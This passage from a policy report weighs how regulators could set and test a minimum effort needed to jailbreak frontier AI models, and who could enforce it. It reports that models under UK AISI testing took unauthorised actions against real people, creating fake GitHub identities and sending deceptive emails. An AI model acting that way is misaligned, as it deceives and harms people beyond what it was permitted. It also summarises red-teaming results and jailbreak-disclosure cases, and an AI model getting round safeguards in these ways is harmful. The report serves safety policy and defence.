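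The frameworks' wording matters most for enforcement. Many use terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and a company can hardly violate a commitment to consider something. Companies also tend to commit to developing safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

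Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Without a stated limit on risk, Clymer and colleagues' method can't produce a minimum.

Stelling and colleagues describe a better kind of commitment, based on measurements of both how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. If the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must meet a set standard, or the company pauses. To use invented numbers, a company might commit to meeting the hypothetical 40-hour rule if its model raises novices' scores on a weapons-planning test by 20 percentage points. The company should also explain why meeting that rule would keep the risk within its limit. A framework with a few commitments like this would give California's attorney general something definite to enforce.

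Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. One company could relax its safeguards because another had done so, and both would still be following their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification.

The scores deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, and based their criteria on an earlier proposal for how these frameworks should look. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a document may not reflect what a company does. A low score therefore doesn't show that a company's safeguards are weak. Anthropic's thousands of hours of bounties, for example, would protect people even if its framework didn't promise them. But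 SB 53 holds companies to the document, so a company with excellent safeguards and a vague framework could let the safeguards deteriorate without breaking the law.

A framework that combined companies' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A regulator or a large customer could ask each company why it hadn't adopted a commitment that a competitor already had.

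The size of the fines also matters, though perhaps less than the wording. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue. Delaying a major release by a week to repeat a failed test could easily cost more. The EU's maximum fine for breaking Article 55 would be 600 times as large for the same company, but the EU would first have to establish what "sufficiently robust" means.

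### The rules side by side

| Rule | Duty | Number | Attacker assumed | Assessor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Give safe answers, refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest | At least 90% safe answers; reference marks of at least 95% refusal and at most 5% over-refusal | None for the pass marks, which use prepared questions | The company or a third party; officials consider the results at filing | No fine in the standard; possible trouble with filing |
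| EU, Article 55 and the code of practice | Test models against attackers and reduce systemic risks; under the code, make safeguards sufficiently robust | None for robustness | Depends on the developer's risk scenarios; the code mentions jailbreaking and fine-tuning | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the AI Office reviews | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
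| EU, intimate-image and child-abuse-material ban | Don't provide a system made for such material, or one that foreseeably produces it without reasonable safeguards | None | A user who can reproduce the result; skill not specified | The AI Office or national authorities | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None for safeguards, unless the developer chooses one | Whatever the framework assumes | The developer; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
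| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None for safeguards, unless the developer chooses one | Whatever the framework assumes | The developer; the state enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

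## Who could set, test and enforce a threshold

A minimum-effort rule needs somebody to set the minimum, skilled attackers to test whether a model meets it, and an authority that can act when a model fails. No existing body can do all three well. The UK institute has the best public record of testing safeguards but can't stop a release, while the US Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market without publishing any test.

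### What Washington has set up

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing AI models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

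The order is far from a minimum-effort rule. The benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how hard its safeguards are to defeat, and they leave out biology and chemistry. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. But a minimum-effort rule would have to specify which models it covers, and the NSA's list could help with that.

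Officials had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and met companies to discuss it the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

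Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, although The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) says officials were considering adding them. Companies are supposed to submit nearly launch-ready versions, which would suit a test of safeguards because earlier versions might lack their final classifiers.

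Thirty days would be long enough for the hypothetical 40-hour test, because the 29 pairs of attackers could all do their 40 hours in the same week. The government would have more trouble finding 58 skilled people it could allow into the high-security environments where it reportedly plans to keep the models.

The framework may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk (quoted in 高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). 高 points to the suspension of Fable 5 and to the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first limited to trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving customers one by one.

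On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee them all. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient evaluator, agree on an easy test and still comply with the accord.

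Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that their commitments might later become law. A legislature that wanted to set a minimum for how hard safeguards must be to defeat could keep the accord's outside evaluator and add a test and a pass mark, which the accord lacks.

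On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The practices include severity scores and outside auditors, but they mainly cover models that misbehave on their own. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action doesn't count as a "control incident" if an adversary instructed it, which presumably excludes most jailbreaks.

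### Six candidates

| Candidate | Power over a release | Ability to test safeguards | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the NSA | None of their own, though the Commerce Department has used export controls | Access to leading US models and classified facilities, but CAISI has little money | Political pressure; the NSA also has uses for hacking tools |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Long record of breaking safeguards | Needs developers' goodwill to get access |
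| EU AI Office | Can demand access, order recalls and impose fines | Can bring in outside experts | Belongs to a Commission that also promotes European AI companies |
| Licensed private auditors | None, unless a law requires their approval | Specialist staff and software | Developers are their customers |
| Standards bodies | None, unless a law adopts their standards | They write test methods but don't usually run tests | Companies' employees help write the standards |
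| Frontier Model Forum | None | Members' own red teams and data | Members would be judging themselves |

CAISI has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Companies give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Testing those versions shows how much help a perfect jailbreak would provide. CAISI would also need the versions released to the public to measure how hard such a jailbreak is to find.

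CAISI's weakness is its small budget. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. At a made-up rate of $500 an hour, one full run of the hypothetical 40-hour test would cost $1.16 million in labour, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for eight runs. Gray Swan (2026) mentions five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a single announcement. Testing those five for both biological and cyber misuse would take ten runs, more than CAISI could pay for even if it tested no other company's models and investigated no reported jailbreaks.

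CAISI also lacks stability. It hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement left after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports. The government has since renamed it CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in the title, and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the connection could bring CAISI more money.

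The NSA has the expertise to test cyber capabilities, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it could have its own uses for a model that hacks well. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency could reasonably set the threshold and publish results, with the NSA helping on classified cyber tests.

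The UK's AISI has the experience to do the testing, and CNAS credits it with developing one of the strongest automated attacks on closed models. But it relies on agreements with developers, so a developer that expected to fail could decline to be tested.

Skilled testers can also cause damage. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that AISI had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards for the test. An official tester would therefore need securely isolated test environments as well as good attackers.

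**The EU AI Office** comes closest to being an existing enforcer. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the Office could hire people to attack one. If the Office judged the current code of practice inadequate, the act would also let the Commission replace it with common rules, which might include a minimum number of hours. Companies couldn't easily avoid such a rule without giving up European customers. The drawback is that most of the companies affected would be American, and they could accuse the Commission of using a safety rule to protect European competitors.

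**Licensed private auditors.** Private firms can hire specialists faster than most governments. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate as a defence. A second bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to join a state register and would have let the public report misconduct. Legislators may have changed or dropped either bill since.

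A register could help regulators find bad auditors, but developers could still choose the auditor most likely to pass them. Gray Swan tests models privately for AI companies and also ranks them in public. It says it pays for the public rankings itself, controls the findings and has a policy on conflicts of interest. Those are sensible precautions, but Gray Swan also developed 12 of its 17 public benchmarks with Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies and makes its own models. A law could reduce the conflict by having the regulator charge developers a fee, then choose and pay the auditor.

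According to 高, Google has proposed that an independent body, supported by the industry and supervised by the federal government, verify voluntary safety audits. That body could enforce a rule on the minimum effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards if the audits were mandatory and the threshold were fixed.

Standards bodies could define "universal jailbreak", "skilled attacker" and an hour of work, so that auditors in different countries measure the same thing. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Young and Cantwell, would establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools. Standards bodies are a poor choice for setting the threshold itself, because how much harm is acceptable isn't a technical question.

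The Frontier Model Forum is better suited to sharing information than to setting the threshold. It has already arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to exchange safety data. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on the others, so these exchanges could speed up repairs. But if the Forum chose the threshold, its members would probably agree on one they could all meet.

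The most practical arrangement is probably for a legislature to set the acceptable level of harm, a civilian regulator to convert that into the minimum number of hours it must take to defeat the safeguards, and the attacks to be run by testers the developer can't choose.

### What to do with a reported jailbreak

Even a well-funded tester will miss jailbreaks that customers find later. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for these. Officials would:

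1. receive the report
2. reproduce the jailbreak and try variations on it
3. test it on other companies' models
4. assess how serious it is
5. share the findings within the government and decide what the public can safely know
6. match the response to the risk

CNAS proposes assessing a jailbreak on four axes. "Universality" is how many requests and subjects the jailbreak covers. "Depth" is whether it works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out itself. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting help is, and "diffusion" is how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak.

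Neither Anthropic's draft scale nor the Forum's has a separate axis for depth. Such an axis would be useful in a minimum-effort rule, because AISI needed much longer to extend its Fable 5 jailbreak to agentic work than to get single answers. A law could set different minimums for single answers and agentic work.

CNAS's process is weakest at its first step, because many people who find jailbreaks, especially outside the United States, may not want to hand them to the NSA. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the trouble they also have reporting jailbreaks to developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting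 security flaws.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents to their disclosure. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore not be allowed to warn the other companies. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and can tell other affected companies about it.

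Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would verify the identities of people who report jailbreaks, accept reports all year and grade each jailbreak against a common standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments simultaneously, and give developers a limited time to fix the jailbreak before the finder could publish it. Developers would fund the rewards, and the clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks it received, how serious they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

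Software security has had a coordinator like this, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Gleave has some stake in the proposal, since his organization, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and could do some of the clearing house's work. Still, a clearing house seems like a better first contact than the NSA, and it could pass serious cases to the process CNAS describes.

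### Approval before release or checks afterwards

A regulator could require models to pass a test before release, or test them afterwards. Advance approval could stop a badly protected model before anyone misuses it, but it would also delay well-protected models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already calls the unpublished US framework a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan.

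Checks after a model's release can be more realistic. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got usable help with planning an attack from each of them in under 12 hours. They met some resistance on all four platforms, including refusals and account suspensions, so the 12-hour figure reflects some of the account-level defences that other tests often leave out.

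The results don't show that the models would have failed the 40-hour rule. GAO wasn't looking for universal jailbreaks, and its scenarios involved explosives and the electrical grid rather than biological weapons. GAO agreed with Anthropic that its own trials were too few to reach statistical significance or compare platforms. But a regulator could use covert tests as spot checks and order a full test when a model does badly on one.

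A hosted model could reasonably go on sale after a short test and take a full one within a few months, because its developer can still repair or withdraw it. The most dangerous models should have to pass the full test before going on sale. For open-weight models, any capability test has to come before release.

### How much to keep secret

A regulator has good reasons to keep its test questions and best attacks secret, but much more of the US framework than that is secret. In a September letter, a coalition of 28 groups, ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage and makes it easier for large ones to influence the regulator (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026).

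Writing in The Daily Signal, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works. A minimum-effort rule could likewise make public the required hours, the assumed attacker and each model's result, but keep the successful jailbreaks secret. GAO did much the same when it published how long its tests took but withheld its methods.

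### When someone breaks a model that passed

If strangers break a model that passed, it might seem fair to count them as one more pair in the original test and then add enough pairs to bring the total to 46, the number needed when one pair succeeds.

But the strangers aren't a fair sample, because nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. If 1,000 pairs each had a 1% chance of breaking the model, about ten would succeed, even though the model was well within the limit. The regulator should therefore treat the repair and the retest separately. The developer would have to fix the jailbreak by a deadline because other people could use it. The regulator would order a new test if the jailbreak relied on a better attack method, or if several groups broke the model independently.

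The law would have to define when the repair period starts. If it started when a developer acknowledged a report, developers would have a reason not to reply. Under that rule, Barton-Cooper's email to SpaceXAI might never have started the period. Starting it when the clearing house delivers the report would solve this, and the clearing house's records would show who was late.

### Updating the number

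A new attack method can cut the time needed to break most models. Developers will probably then ask the regulator to lower the minimum, but a broken model is as dangerous as it was before. If 40 hours was long enough to deter most attackers, a model that now takes five hours to break protects people less. The regulator should keep the minimum and update the attacks in its test, even if several models then fail.

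The threshold should change with evidence about harm, for example if attackers turn out to be more patient than expected, models become more dangerous or open-weight models catch up. A regulator could review it every six months without returning to the legislature. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Those meetings could help the regulator decide when the test needs new attacks, but developers shouldn't have a vote on the threshold.

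### Protecting testers and ordinary users

People who look for jailbreaks without permission usually violate the developer's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say existing legal protections for security researchers may not cover them, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from these protections. Cyber tests could also expose testers to prosecution. AISI's experience shows that a test can reach real targets by accident, and the June order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally.

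A law could protect people who test on their own systems, report promptly and keep dangerous answers private, but it shouldn't protect someone who uses a jailbreak against a real target, even if they call it research. Someone planning an attack could still pose as a tester, so the clearing house has good reason to check identities before it helps anyone.

Ordinary users need protection from over-refusal, which none of the accord's four layers provides. The regulator should measure over-refusal on the same model version and settings used in the attack test. Otherwise a developer could submit a strict configuration for the attack test and a relaxed one for the over-refusal test.

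### Alternatives to a threshold

Some people would rather make developers pay for the harm their models cause than tell them how strong their safeguards must be. Developers know more about their models than legislators do, so the threat of a lawsuit could lead them to find the cheapest effective protection. Courts could also consider everything a developer did instead of relying on a single threshold.

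Liability works less well for disasters. A biological attack could cause more damage than any company could pay for, and the victims would have to show that the model made a difference. The threat of lawsuits can also discourage safety work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid recording risks because the records could help prove negligence. Companies may also get the law changed. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. It withdrew its support after public criticism.

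Supporters of disclosure would require developers to publish how their safeguards perform and rely on public pressure to improve them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith alone. Publishing how many hours safeguards take to defeat, and how long repairs take, would avoid an arbitrary cut-off and give regulators better data if they wanted to set one later. However, customers have little reason to pay for safeguards that stop other people from carrying out biological attacks, and strict filters annoy them. A public ranking would also help attackers find the model with the weakest safeguards.

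A third alternative is tiered access, which reserves the most capable models for verified customers. The June order uses it for cybersecurity, so that defenders can repair their systems before the public gets the model. Tiered access protects people even if nobody knows how to build strong safeguards. But it can shut out small companies and independent researchers, and the White House hasn't published its list of trusted partners or how it chooses them.

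Tiered access could also soften the main penalty in a minimum-effort rule, which is removal from the market. If a model failed the 40-hour test, its developer could keep selling it to verified customers while improving the safeguards, and open it to the public once it passed.
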